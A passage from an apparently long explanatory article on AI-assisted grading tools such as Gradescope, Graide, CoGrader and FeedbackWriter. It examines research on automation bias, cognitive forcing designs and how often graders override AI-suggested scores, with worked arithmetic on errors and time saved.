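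Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recommended a swap, and in a quarter of the questions it chose the wrong ingredient to remove.

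Some participants saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note about the AI's confidence. Others, in the forcing designs, had to click to see the recommendation, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. Another group had no AI.

| Outcome | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
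| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but people with forcing still did much worse than people with no AI. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and 67% with forcing. Overall performance barely changed because forcing seems to have made people ignore some good advice as well as some bad advice.

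The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than waiting. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort get the whole swap right more often (11% rather than 2%), but the improvement among people who enjoy it less wasn't statistically significant.

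Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. The failure was clearest among people less inclined towards mental effort. The same review describes other work in which people judged an assessment better when it was presented as a question than when they were given a causal explanation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

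A warning takes less effort than a forced pause but may be less effective. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, had six analysts identify the topics in school improvement plans. The analysts agreed with the AI 55% of the time when they hadn't seen its suggestions and 73% when they had. When the researchers told them to be sceptical because of anchoring, agreement was still 71%. The analysts also worked faster after the warning, but this may reflect practice, because they always did those documents last.

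Some course designers have avoided the problem by having people grade first. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants finished grading before they saw any AI-drafted feedback, because their instructors worried about over-reliance. This prevents the AI from influencing the score, but the AI also saves no time on scoring.

In the effort model, a grader who must judge first spends k on every script, including those the AI got right. A 10-second pause before accepting each of 1,000 scores takes almost three hours, and if 100 of the scores are wrong, nine tenths of that time is spent on correct ones. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. In marking, these might be scores near a grade boundary or scores a second AI disagrees with.

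### The argument for keeping overrides difficult

More correction isn't always better, because an easy override also makes it easier for graders to replace good scores with worse ones. If the AI is usually right, perhaps it is useful for overriding a score to take a little extra effort.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, studied how professional radiologists combined their own information with an AI's predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports that the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists showed automation neglect, meaning they gave the AI's advice too little weight, which is roughly the opposite of automation bias. A grader with the same tendency would replace good suggested scores with worse ones of their own.

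The risk grows as the AI improves. Suppose a share p of suggested scores is wrong, and a grader corrects a share c of the wrong ones but spoils a share s of the right ones. If every error counts the same, review reduces the number of errors only when

p × c > (1 − p) × s

If 10% of the AI's scores are wrong and the grader corrects 70% of those, review improves accuracy as long as the grader changes fewer than 7.8% of the right scores to wrong ones. If only 2% are wrong and the grader still corrects 70% of them, the limit falls to 1.4%. A grader who improved accuracy with last year's AI could therefore reduce it with a more accurate AI this year, even while reviewing in the same way.

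Beck and colleagues' results also give the objection some support. When people had to enter a figure, they changed fewer right suggestions but also corrected fewer wrong ones. Accuracy stayed about the same overall, in a test where four of the seven suggestions were wrong. If graders' behaviour changed in the same way on an exam where nine out of ten suggested scores were right, accuracy would probably rise, because there would be many more right scores that they might otherwise change.

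But this doesn't mean marking tools should make overrides slow. Entering a figure makes people work out the right answer, and graders already enter one whenever they override a score. Extra clicks and totals to redo by hand don't help graders judge an answer, so there is little reason to expect them to stop bad overrides more often than good ones. Beck and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of effort, and an experiment that did would be useful.

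The radiology result is also a limited guide to marking. The radiologists showed no improvement on average, but that result doesn't come from comparing easy overrides with hard ones, so it doesn't show that they made good predictions worse because overriding was easy. People also don't always give AI too little weight, since the Greek teachers gave too much weight to a plainly wrong score.

Beck and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the errors left after people review machine suggestions are more systematic than the errors people make on their own. In marking, random slips on different rubric items partly cancel out in a student's total, but an AI that favours long essays will favour the same students every time. Graders are less likely to correct that bias when overriding a score is difficult.

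If graders are replacing good scores with worse ones, an institution could address this more directly by having another grader review large changes, along with a sample of unchanged scores so that people who disagree with the AI aren't the only ones checked. This takes staff time, but unlike a slow interface, it can distinguish good overrides from bad ones.

Frequent overriding may also fade with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure. The drop in rejections could mean either that the radiologists had learned when to trust the AI or that they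 had stopped checking it so carefully. Rejection rates also varied widely, with some radiologists rejecting half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

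## Gradescope: correcting many answers at once

The Greek teachers and the crowdworkers corrected one value at a time, but Gradescope, a marking platform from Turnitin, lets a grader fix dozens of scores with a click. Its AI suggests groups of matching answers but not scores, and the grader marks each group as if it were a single answer. If the AI puts a student's answer in the wrong group, that answer receives a score meant for a different one.

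### How the grouping works

The instructor uploads a blank copy of the exam and draws a box around each question. According to Gradescope's current guide for instructors, *AI-assisted grading and answer groups*, the software lays each student's page over the blank one and extracts the differences, which should be only the handwriting. The AI can then group multiple-choice answers, and mathematical or English answers that fit on one line. For longer answers, it groups only the blank ones, and the grader forms the other groups by hand.

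The grader then works through four steps:

1. A review page shows one answer from each suggested group, with the group's name and size.
2. The grader opens a group to see all its answers, takes out any that don't belong, and clicks "Confirm & Review Next Group." If two groups contain the same answer, the grader can merge them.
3. The grader drags leftover answers into a group, makes new groups for them, or leaves them to mark individually.
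4. The marking screen shows the group's name, its size and one sample answer. The grader selects the rubric items that apply, and everyone in the group gets the same score and the same comment.

If more papers arrive later, the AI tries to sort them into the existing groups, and the grader has to confirm those groups again.

### Why sign-off comes before scoring

Karayev and Gutowski write in *Turnitin Tech Talk* that they designed this process after noticing that instructors spent much of their time looking at the same correct answer again and again. An AI that reads handwriting could remove the repetition, but it still made mistakes, so they wanted instructors to verify the groups of answers before marking them.

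An early prototype displayed the word "autograde." The designers removed it because the AI only helps form groups, and because they wanted instructors to see it as help rather than a replacement. They also changed "cluster," a technical term that meant little to instructors, to "group."

Putting sign-off first has another advantage, not mentioned in the paper. The grader decides whether the answers match before scoring them, so there is no suggested score on the screen to anchor the grader's judgment.

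More than a dozen teaching assistants and instructors tried an early version while the designers watched in silence. People skipped the pop-up instructions, struggled to find a clearly visible button, and tried keyboard shortcuts that did nothing. Almost all tried to drag answers into groups. The designers added dragging and shortcuts. They also added a zoom control, because some people wanted a grid of answers and others wanted to see them almost one at a time. The designers don't say whether anyone overlooked a misplaced answer. But if people skip instructions, a pop-up telling them to check each group carefully probably won't help much.

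The process has barely changed since. An earlier version of Gradescope's guide describes the same steps, and the release notes from January 2024 to May 2026 list no AI-suggested scores. The relevant additions are limits on who can edit a rubric (April 2025), a confirmation box that shows the number of students before grades go out (March 2026), and full keyboard control of the grouping page (May 2026).

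### Forty answers, two in the wrong group

Suppose the right answer to a two-point question is 8 KiB. Gradescope suggests a group of 40 answers, but one is 6 KiB and another is 8 MiB, and neither deserves any points. Assume the grader needs 10 seconds to mark an answer individually and one second to check one in a grid, and makes no other mistakes.

| Method | Time | Wrong scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
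| Mark each answer individually | 40 × 10 = 400 seconds | 0 |
| Check the whole group, mark it once, mark the two strays individually | 40 + 10 + 20 = 70 seconds | 0 |
| Confirm the group without checking, mark it once | 10 seconds | 2 |

Even with an extra minute for checking, the grader saves five and a half minutes. The real saving may be smaller, because people speed up when they see the same answer repeatedly. Singh, Karayev and colleagues (2017) found in *Gradescope* that the time graders spend on each answer falls rapidly as they mark more answers to the same question. At three seconds per answer, marking individually would take 120 seconds and marking and checking the group would take 49, a saving of just over a minute.

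A grader who skips the check is unlikely to notice the problem later. The marking screen shows one sample answer, and if the software picks it at random, it has a 95% chance of being one of the 38 correct ones. The two students would each get two points they hadn't earned and have no reason to complain.

Looking at only some of the answers isn't very effective either. If the grader looks at n of the 40 at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the two strays is

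1 − (40 − n)(39 − n) ÷ (40 × 39)

A random check of 10 of the 40 answers has a 44% chance of including at least one of the two strays, and a check of 20 has a 76% chance. To find both reliably, the grader needs to see all 40 answers on the screen, large enough to tell a 6 from an 8 and an M from a K. Gradescope allows this, but the grader has to open the group and look.

The part of the page that the instructor selects also affects how answers are grouped. If the box cuts off the unit, 8 MiB and 8 KiB look identical. If the box is too large, it can include rough work, and UC Berkeley's *Exam Grading*, a guide for course staff, warns that this can cause wrong groupings. It would probably also help to start with the answers the AI grouped with the least confidence, so that a grader in a hurry would see the most likely mistakes. Gradescope's guide doesn't describe this ordering.

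### Changing scores that are already in

Suppose a grader using Gradescope decides halfway through to deduct half a point for a wrong unit instead of a full point. She edits the rubric item once, and the score changes for every student who already has it, as the University of Manchester's *Managing submissions and grading a Gradescope homework assignment* warns staff. In the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Giving Students Effective Feedback in a Large Introductory Class*, an instructor recalls that changing a rubric used to mean searching a pile of paper for dozens of affected exams.

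The Berkeley guide recommends grouping even longer written answers by hand for this reason. Sorting takes most of the time, so grouping is only about as fast as marking the answers individually, but it makes later rubric changes much quicker.

Editing a rubric item helps only when the item itself is wrong. If the grader selected the wrong item for a group, she has to return to the group and select another item. Neither correction would fix the misplaced 6 KiB answer, because the rubric and the group's score are both right. Someone has to find that answer and mark it separately.

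Regrade requests carry a similar risk. When a student challenges a score, the grader can change it for that student alone (the default) or for the whole group. If everyone in the group got the wrong score, changing the group fixes all of them except any that someone marked individually. But if the student's correct answer was misplaced in a group of wrong ones, changing the group gives points to everyone who answered incorrectly. The default is sensible, and a grader should find out why the score was wrong before changing the whole group.

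Bulk changes can also happen by accident. The London School of Economics advises staff that locking a rubric prevents this, but a teaching assistant who finds a problem with a locked rubric can't fix it for everyone. A less restrictive safeguard would be to show how many scores an edit will change before it takes effect. Gradescope's *Grading submissions with rubrics* describes a magnifying glass beside each rubric item that already lists the submissions it applies to, but the grader has to think of clicking it.

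### Graide: reusing the grader's own comments

Graide, which several UK institutions have tried in a pilot, learns from the comments a grader writes. It compares each new answer with those already marked and suggests the comments and marks the grader gave similar work. The grader must accept or reject each suggestion. Inspera, which sells Graide, says suggestions can begin after five marked answers, or typically after 10 to 20 for essays. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* notes that Graide doesn't use a large language model, and compares the grader to a master checking an apprentice's work.

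Confirming a bad group in Gradescope can affect many students. Accepting a wrong suggestion in Graide affects only one at first, but the mistake can spread. Graide's co-founder, Kainth, told Tes that accepting a suggestion makes the model more confident, and that rejecting one makes it "unlearn just as fast." A grader who wrongly accepts a comment on the twelfth script may therefore see it again on the thirtieth, with a higher confidence rating. Checking that the suggestion matches her earlier marking won't help if that marking was wrong.

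### CoGrader: marking against benchmark reports

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CoGrader*, describe a research tool for marking project reports, where no two submissions are alike. (A commercial essay grader that EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026) covers has the same name but is a different product.)

The research tool uses GPT-4o, now an old model, to propose criteria based on the project instructions. The instructor chooses which to use and labels each one "Auto Grade" if they are willing to rely on the AI, or "Score Reference" if they will make the final decision. The AI then scores every report and quotes passages as evidence. After correcting some scores, the instructor picks one strong report and one weak one as benchmarks, and the AI rescores the others against these two. The instructor can still change any of the new scores.

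Four professors or lecturers and eight senior PhD students tested the tool. Each spent about 50 minutes trying it and marking the same five reports from a master's course in data visualisation. On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI's first scores 4.91 for reliability and the rescored ones 6.08. They rated rescoring 6.42 for efficiency, but the researchers didn't report how long marking took with or without the tool.

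The participants' scores correlated with the course's original scores at 0.80 to 0.90, depending on the measure. The letter grades matched less well. In the paper's results table, only 25 of the 60 letter grades were the same as the originals, and one report originally graded B− received grades from C to A−. Some mismatches were to be expected because the course had graded on a curve. The 12 participants marked only with CoGrader, and no comparison group marked the reports without it, so the study can't show whether the tool made grading more or less consistent.

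Participants changed 64% of the AI's scores and comments on the "Score Reference" criteria. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that people were reviewing the output critically, which is plausible, especially as all 12 said they had read nearly every suggested comment. It could also mean the suggestions weren't very good. Five reports in 50 minutes is also a light workload, and an instructor with 60 reports would have more reason to trust the rescoring and move on.

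The study didn't test what happens if an instructor picks a poor benchmark. A poor benchmark could shift the scores of every other report, probably by different amounts, so the instructor couldn't fix them by adding or subtracting the same number of points from each. They would have to choose a new benchmark, run the rescoring again and review the results.

### How much time these tools save

The best evidence for grouping comes from an experiment on a different tool. In *Divide and Correct*, Brooks, Vanderwende and colleagues (2014) had 25 teachers mark short answers both grouped and in an ordinary list. With grouping, the teachers marked substantially faster and gave more feedback. According to slides from Microsoft (2016), 21 of the 25 considered the grouped version faster and 4 preferred the list for speed.

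When Singh and colleagues asked Gradescope users how much marking time it saved them, two thirds of those who responded estimated at least 30%. These estimates cover the whole platform, including digital rubrics and scanned papers, so they don't show how much grouping contributes. Loewen, who teaches religious studies at the University of Alabama, doubts that Gradescope necessarily speeds up marking, because sorting similar answers and adding up scores isn't what takes most faculty the time. His objection is stronger for essays than for one-line answers.

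Inspera advertises that Graide cuts marking from 11.2 minutes per script to 1.2 and lengthens feedback from 23 words to 166. Reading 166 words takes about 40 seconds at an ordinary pace, which would leave the grader roughly half a minute for the student's work. If the figures are right, graders are either marking very short answers or not reading everything they approve.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pensieve Grader*, report a 65% saving for their company's tool, which reads handwritten answers in science, mathematics and computing, proposes scores and rates its confidence in each. Instructors can hide the AI's scores or require graders to confirm them. The 65% comes from a formula rather than a stopwatch:

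time with the tool = average time per answer × (all answers − correct high-confidence answers)

The formula assumes that graders review the high-confidence scores that are wrong and spend no time on those that are right. But a grader can't tell which are which without looking. High-confidence scores were 95.4% accurate, so a 65% time saving on 1,000 answers implies about 681 high-confidence scores, 31 of them wrong. A grader who skipped all 681 would save slightly more time than advertised and leave those 31 errors in place. A grader who checked them all would save less, and how much less depends on how quickly people can check a score, which the company didn't measure.

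### When one decision affects 40 students

Marking 40 answers with one click doesn't always produce more wrong scores on average than marking them individually. Suppose a grader selects the wrong rubric item 2% of the time. Marking 40 identical answers individually would produce 0.8 wrong scores on average. Marking them as a group would produce the same average, because there is a 2% chance that all 40 are wrong and otherwise none are.

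A mistake in grading a whole group is worse, but it is easier to discover. If each student who lost points has a 5% chance of asking for a regrade, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 40 will ask, and the grader can then correct all their scores together. If only two students lost points because their answers were in the wrong group, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will ask, and correcting one score wouldn't correct the other.

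Regrade requests won't reveal mistakes in students' favour, so someone else needs to look for those. With grouped answers, a second grader can review the score for 40 matching answers in about the time it takes to review one, so it makes sense to check the largest groups before releasing grades. The second grader should also look through the answers, since a score that is right for the sample may be wrong for an answer grouped with it by mistake.

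## FeedbackWriter: suggestions that must be inserted by hand

FeedbackWriter, a research tool from the University of Michigan, uses AI to draft a comment on every rubric item in an essay, but a comment reaches the student only if the grader inserts it. In Gradescope, by contrast, one click can put the same comment on forty papers. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of FeedbackWriter in a large economics course, along with logs of what graders did with the suggestions.

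### What is empty and what isn't

The essays test whether students understand economic concepts, and each has about 35 rubric items. One item asks students to identify almond milk and oat milk as substitutes in consumption. For each item, GPT-4o picks out the relevant sentences, judges whether they satisfy the item, and drafts a comment.

The grader sees the essay on the left, with those sentences highlighted, and a box for each rubric item on the right. Each box contains the AI's judgement, shown as a coloured checkbox, and up to two suggested comments. The AI wrote one for this essay, and the instructors wrote the other in an earlier semester. Selecting a box scrolls the essay to the highlighted evidence.

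The grader can reverse a judgement with one click. The AI's comment then switches from praise to criticism or back, so the grader doesn't have to rewrite it. In the effort model described earlier, this override takes almost no extra effort.

Lu and colleagues left the final comment field empty "to discourage overreliance on AI." The grader can insert either suggestion with a click, edit it, or write something else. The final score field also starts empty, but the AI has already set a checkbox for each rubric item when the grader opens the essay, and that judgement stands unless the grader changes it. All the teaching assistants interviewed said they used these judgements to assign scores.

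FeedbackWriter's design drew on an earlier study, *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays* (Lu, Mahesh and colleagues, 2025), in which five teaching assistants compared their own comments with the AI's over 20 one-hour sessions. Almost all said they would read the essay and judge it themselves before looking at the AI's feedback. Graders in the later trial also described working this way, but FeedbackWriter doesn't require it. Mark-first review would, because graders must record a judgement before they can see the AI's.

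### The trial

The trial ran from January to April 2025 with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants, each responsible for one section of the course. Students wrote two essays. For each, they submitted a first draft, received comments, and handed in a revised draft. For the first essay, randomly chosen teaching assistants used FeedbackWriter, while the others used similar software without AI. The groups swapped for the second essay.

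| Outcome | FeedbackWriter | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-draft quality | 47% | 50% |
| Final-draft quality | 69% | 67% |
| Average improvement | 23 points | 17 points |
| Post-test score | 59% | 56% |
| Length of feedback | 286 words | 157 words |

After adjusting for first-draft quality and differences between students and graders, Lu and colleagues found that FeedbackWriter raised final-draft quality by 5 percentage points, or about two rubric items. They report this as an effect size of d = 0.50, half a standard deviation, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. They don't show how they calculated it. The unadjusted averages give a smaller figure, because the improvements differed by 6 points and had a standard deviation of 16:

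(23 − 17) ÷ 16 = 0.38

Students didn't do better on the post-test, an optional quiz on the same concepts. The table shows a three-point difference because more of the no-AI scores came from the second quiz, which was much harder. After adjustment, the difference was −0.7 points and not statistically significant. The model also adjusts for final-draft quality, which could hide any learning from writing a better revision, but the model's estimates of that effect are less than half a point.

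Grading took about as long with the AI as without it, even though teaching assistants said in interviews that the suggestions saved time. They may have written each comment faster and used the time saved to write more. With FeedbackWriter, they wrote an average of 10.5 comments on first drafts of the first assignment and 15.1 on the second, compared with 6.6 and 7.5 without AI. Lu and colleagues also say that checking suggestions one by one and editing them took much of the time.

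The two versions differed in more than the AI. FeedbackWriter displayed a box for every rubric item beside the essay, while the no-AI version linked to a spreadsheet of the items. One teaching assistant said having all the items beside the essay made it harder to miss one. A checklist with no AI might have produced some of the benefit, and a third group using one would have shown how much.

### The AI that scored the revisions

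Lu and colleagues scored the drafts with the same kind of AI pipeline that produced FeedbackWriter's suggestions. They didn't use the teaching assistants' scores because those varied too much between graders, and scoring every draft by hand would have taken too long.

The FeedbackWriter paper considers whether an AI might favour text it had written, and replies that students wrote the essays. But the pipeline could still favour students whose graders used FeedbackWriter. Suppose a student explains that the demand curve shifts left, and the AI wrongly marks "a decrease in demand" as missing. If the grader doesn't notice, the student gets a comment about it and adds the expected phrase. The pipeline then marks the item as satisfied and raises the score, although an economist would have accepted the first draft. A student whose grader worked without AI would be less likely to receive that comment.

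To test the scorer, an expert spent more than 13 hours judging 60 randomly chosen essays on 35 rubric items each. The AI matched the expert on 84.6% of the 2,100 judgements, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did only about a point better. This is decent agreement, but the remaining 15.4% is about three times the 5-point effect. If those differences favoured FeedbackWriter's students even modestly, they could account for a good part of the benefit. The published check doesn't compare the AI's accuracy between the two groups.

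### How many judgements the graders changed

According to the paper, graders using FeedbackWriter kept 21,523 of the AI's judgements (88.7%) and changed 2,747 (11.3%). But it also gives an average of 2.83 changes per essay across 703 essays:

2.83 × 703 ≈ 1,990

That is 757 fewer changes than the other figure and gives an override rate of about 8%. The average isn't a misprint, because the separate figures for each set of drafts also add up to about 1,990. Multiplying the same table's average number of comments per essay by the number of essays gives almost exactly the paper's total of 6,121, so the table seems sound.

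The paper describes the average as counting how often graders flipped a judgement. That count should be at least as high as the number of changed judgements, since flipping a judgement and then flipping it back adds two flips but no change, yet it is lower. The kept and changed judgements also add up to 24,270, which is 583 fewer than the 24,853 rubric items that graders reportedly evaluated. The paper explains neither gap, so the override rate is best treated as between 8% and 11%.

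*AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026), Michigan Engineering's article about the trial, describes graders as agreeing with the judgements they kept. The logs can't confirm this, because graders may have kept some judgements without checking them.

### Errors that probably remained

The expert check gives a rough idea of how many wrong judgements survived. Suppose the expert was always right and the AI was wrong on 15.4% of the judgements graders saw, or 154 out of every 1,000. If graders changed 113 of the 1,000, at least 41 errors would remain, about a quarter of the original 154. If they changed only 80, at least 74 would remain, nearly half.

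These are minimums because they assume that every change corrected an error. If 20 of the 113 changes made a correct judgement wrong, graders would have fixed 93 errors, leaving 61 original errors and 20 new ones.

The comparison is only indicative, mainly because it relies on one expert. The course's teaching assistants still scored differently from one another after several sessions meant to align their grading, so a careful assistant might well disagree with this expert on some items. The figures also come from different essays, since the expert judged a random sample of 60 from the course, while the logs cover only essays graded with FeedbackWriter. Comparing the graders' final judgements with the expert's on the same essays would give a much better estimate.

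The errors that remained after review were probably more often generous than harsh. Teaching assistants found it easy to correct the AI when it wrongly marked an item as missing, but harder to notice when it wrongly marked one as satisfied. They were glad that it tended to be strict. One explained, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." Lu and colleagues suggest making such tools stricter where there is a choice. This makes sense for comments on a first draft, but if a grader misses a harsh error in a final grade, the student loses marks.

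### Why changes fell on the second assignment

| Drafts | Essays | Changes per essay | Share of about 35 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assignment 1, first | 196 | 4.74 | 14% |
| Assignment 1, final | 190 | 4.38 | 13% |
| Assignment 2, first | 158 | 0.67 | 2% |
| Assignment 2, final | 159 | 0.77 | 2% |

The drop in changes on the second assignment probably doesn't come from graders getting used to the AI and checking it less. The groups had swapped, so the people using FeedbackWriter for that assignment were new to it. Changes also barely fell between the first and final drafts of the same assignment, when the same people were using the tool.

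Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the clearer rubrics they had developed with the instructors. One original item required "a thorough welfare analysis." A teaching assistant who knew the course would know what that involved, but the AI might accept a mention of deadweight loss (the value a market loses when it produces the wrong amount). The new version requires students to explain why deadweight loss exists and to mention that it is quite large. Other edits defined economic terms, listed acceptable alternatives, or specified which part of the essay an item applied to.

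Clearer items probably also helped the graders. In the earlier study, Lu and colleagues found that one teaching assistant expected "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution" to include an explanation of why it would work, while another accepted the name of a suitable policy. A third accepted "alternatives" in place of "substitutes" in one session but decided to deduct points for it in another.

Other research gives this explanation some support. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) found that people and AI disagreed most on checklist items with conditional wording, unclear scope or broad concepts, and reported improvements after revising a checklist. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave AI graders extra context and three sample essays, and had them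 judge each criterion separately. On one essay task, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores for ideas rose from 0.47 to 0.55, where 1 means both ranked the essays in the same order. For Llama 3.1, agreement on ideas didn't improve, and agreement on word choice fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

But rewriting a rubric can increase agreement without improving the marking. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had an AI rewrite the rubric clauses that a panel of AI judges disagreed about most. This made the judges agree with each other more than rewriting other clauses did, but it didn't measurably bring them closer to human experts. The Michigan team had an advantage, since its instructors could say what each item was supposed to mean. But a precise item can still be narrower than the original. A student who analyses welfare well but never says that the deadweight loss is large could now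 fail an item that a thoughtful grader would once have given them credit for.

The second assignment may also have been easier to judge, since the instructors thought its rubric was more straightforward and better broken down. The paper gives a single accuracy figure for both assignments, so the drop in changes doesn't prove that the AI became more accurate.

### Why graders rarely corrected highlights

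Graders changed at least 1,990 judgements but moved a highlight only 11 times in 703 essays. They told the researchers that they used highlights only to find evidence. Once they had found the right passage and made a decision, moving the highlight seemed pointless, whereas a wrong judgement would affect the score.

The graders cared about showing students where a problem was, and several typed a quotation or section title into their comments to students. The graders edited 806 comments after inserting them but asked the AI for a new draft only 230 times, because fixing the wording themselves was usually quicker.

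So the near absence of corrections doesn't mean the highlights were accurate. A developer who trained a model on the untouched highlights would be treating them as approved, when graders had only found them good enough to use. An institution that wanted to keep the highlights as evidence for a score would need to ask graders to confirm them, perhaps only on a sample of items.

### Do links to evidence help?

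Teaching assistants in both Michigan studies said highlights made the AI's mistakes easier to understand and correct. Neither study compared the tool with and without highlights, but two experiments on tasks other than marking compared different kinds of support.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages retrieved by a search program, and a third had an AI's explanation of the answer. The published averages for accuracy and acceptance make it possible to work out roughly how many errors each group caught:

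| Support | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Retrieved passages | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% |

With explanations, people were faster and very unlikely to reject a right answer, but they missed more than half of the wrong ones. With passages, they could still catch errors but over-corrected more. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people seemed to do best with the whole text, although its advantage over passages wasn't statistically significant.

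FeedbackWriter's highlights partly avoid this problem because the rest of the essay is on the same screen. But the AI bases its judgement on the sentences it picks out, so if it overlooks a relevant one, the highlight and the judgement will both be wrong. One teaching assistant in the earlier study worried about missing sentences that the AI hadn't highlighted.

The second experiment suggests that the pre-set judgement may be more of a problem than the highlights. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check factual claims about which a Google DeepMind system was unsure. Search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict, which they couldn't see, was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, not a significant difference. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict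 helped even more when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided checkers when it was wrong.

FeedbackWriter shows evidence and a verdict together, but not the written reasoning. Jain and colleagues found no significant harm from showing a verdict alone, so their results don't settle how this combination would perform. They do raise doubts about Lu and colleagues' proposal to display how often graders have kept the AI's judgement on each rubric item. These rates could direct attention to troublesome items, but graders might also take a high rate as proof of accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing a verdict with a confidence score led to over-reliance.

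In a later round, when people had become better at checking facts on their own, evidence no longer helped them, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A tool that helps new teaching assistants might therefore do little for experienced ones.

### Empty fields and pre-filled ones

Graders using FeedbackWriter had to insert the AI's comments by hand, but its judgements were already in place. The AI offered a comment on each of the 24,853 rubric items, and the logs show that graders inserted 3,141 of them, or 13%. They left about nine in ten of the judgements unchanged. This isn't a fair test of pre-filling, since no student needs 35 comments on an essay. But the two rates are weak evidence of the suggestions' quality, because a grader who did nothing rejected the comment and accepted the judgement.

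In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) compared the two approaches directly. They recruited 410 people online to label quotations from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotations, mostly about Covid vaccination. Some participants saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text and had to select any they agreed with. Another group saw those labels already selected.

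Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. All five chose 8% without suggestions and 38% when the labels were pre-selected, the highest figure for any format. Entering labels by hand reduced the AI's influence somewhat, but seeing the suggestions at all had a much larger effect. Graders who start with an empty comment field therefore choose each comment themselves, but they might not have raised the same point without the suggestion.

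People took 54 seconds per quotation with no suggestions, 66 seconds with pre-selected labels, and 78 seconds with text suggestions. Both groups with suggestions also had to rate them, which probably explains some of the extra time.

FeedbackWriter could extend its insert-by-hand rule to judgements by leaving each checkbox blank and keeping the highlights. The grader would click once per item to mark it "satisfied" or "missing." At two seconds per click, 35 items would add 70 seconds to each essay. The record would then show which items a grader had decided and which nobody had reached, although a hurried grader could still click through without reading. Hiding the AI's verdict until after the click would also prevent it from anchoring the grader's decision.

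### What greater consistency could mean

Scores varied less between teaching assistants when they used FeedbackWriter. Lu and colleagues present this as a benefit, and it could well be one. Teaching assistants said the AI caught mistakes they had missed and made them think harder about what the rubric required. If the AI reminded lenient and strict graders of the same criteria, their scores should become more alike and more accurate.

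Shared anchoring would also make scores more alike. Suppose two graders who work independently are each right on 85% of yes-or-no rubric items. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%

Now suppose both see the same AI judgement, which is also right 85% of the time. Each keeps it on 90% of items and reverses it on the other 10%, without being any better at picking out the wrong ones. They agree when both keep it or both reverse it:

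0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

But each grader is now right only when they keep a correct judgement or reverse a wrong one:

0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78%

Their agreement rose by more than seven points, but their accuracy fell by seven. The graders in the trial were surely better than these at choosing what to change, but measuring consistency alone couldn't show that.

The same problem affects one of Lu and colleagues' arguments for their AI scorer. They cite the 88.7% match between the AI's judgements and the graders' final ones as evidence that the scorer is valid, but those graders had seen the AI's judgements first. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 0.47 out of 1 against labels that people had chosen without help, but 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The expert's 84.6% is better evidence if the expert worked without seeing the AI's answers, which Lu and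 colleagues don't specify.

Comparing each group's scores with reference scores set without AI could distinguish anchoring from better marking. If FeedbackWriter helped graders apply the rubric properly, their scores would be closer to the reference than those of graders working without AI. If it mainly anchored them, their scores would be closer to each other but no closer to the reference, and their remaining mistakes would tend to match the AI's.

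## The Jisc pilot: marking before seeing the AI's view

If a grader writes down a score before seeing the AI's, the AI can't have influenced that score. Jisc, which provides digital services to UK colleges and universities, came to favour a version of mark-first review during a year-long pilot of AI marking.

### The pilot and its evidence

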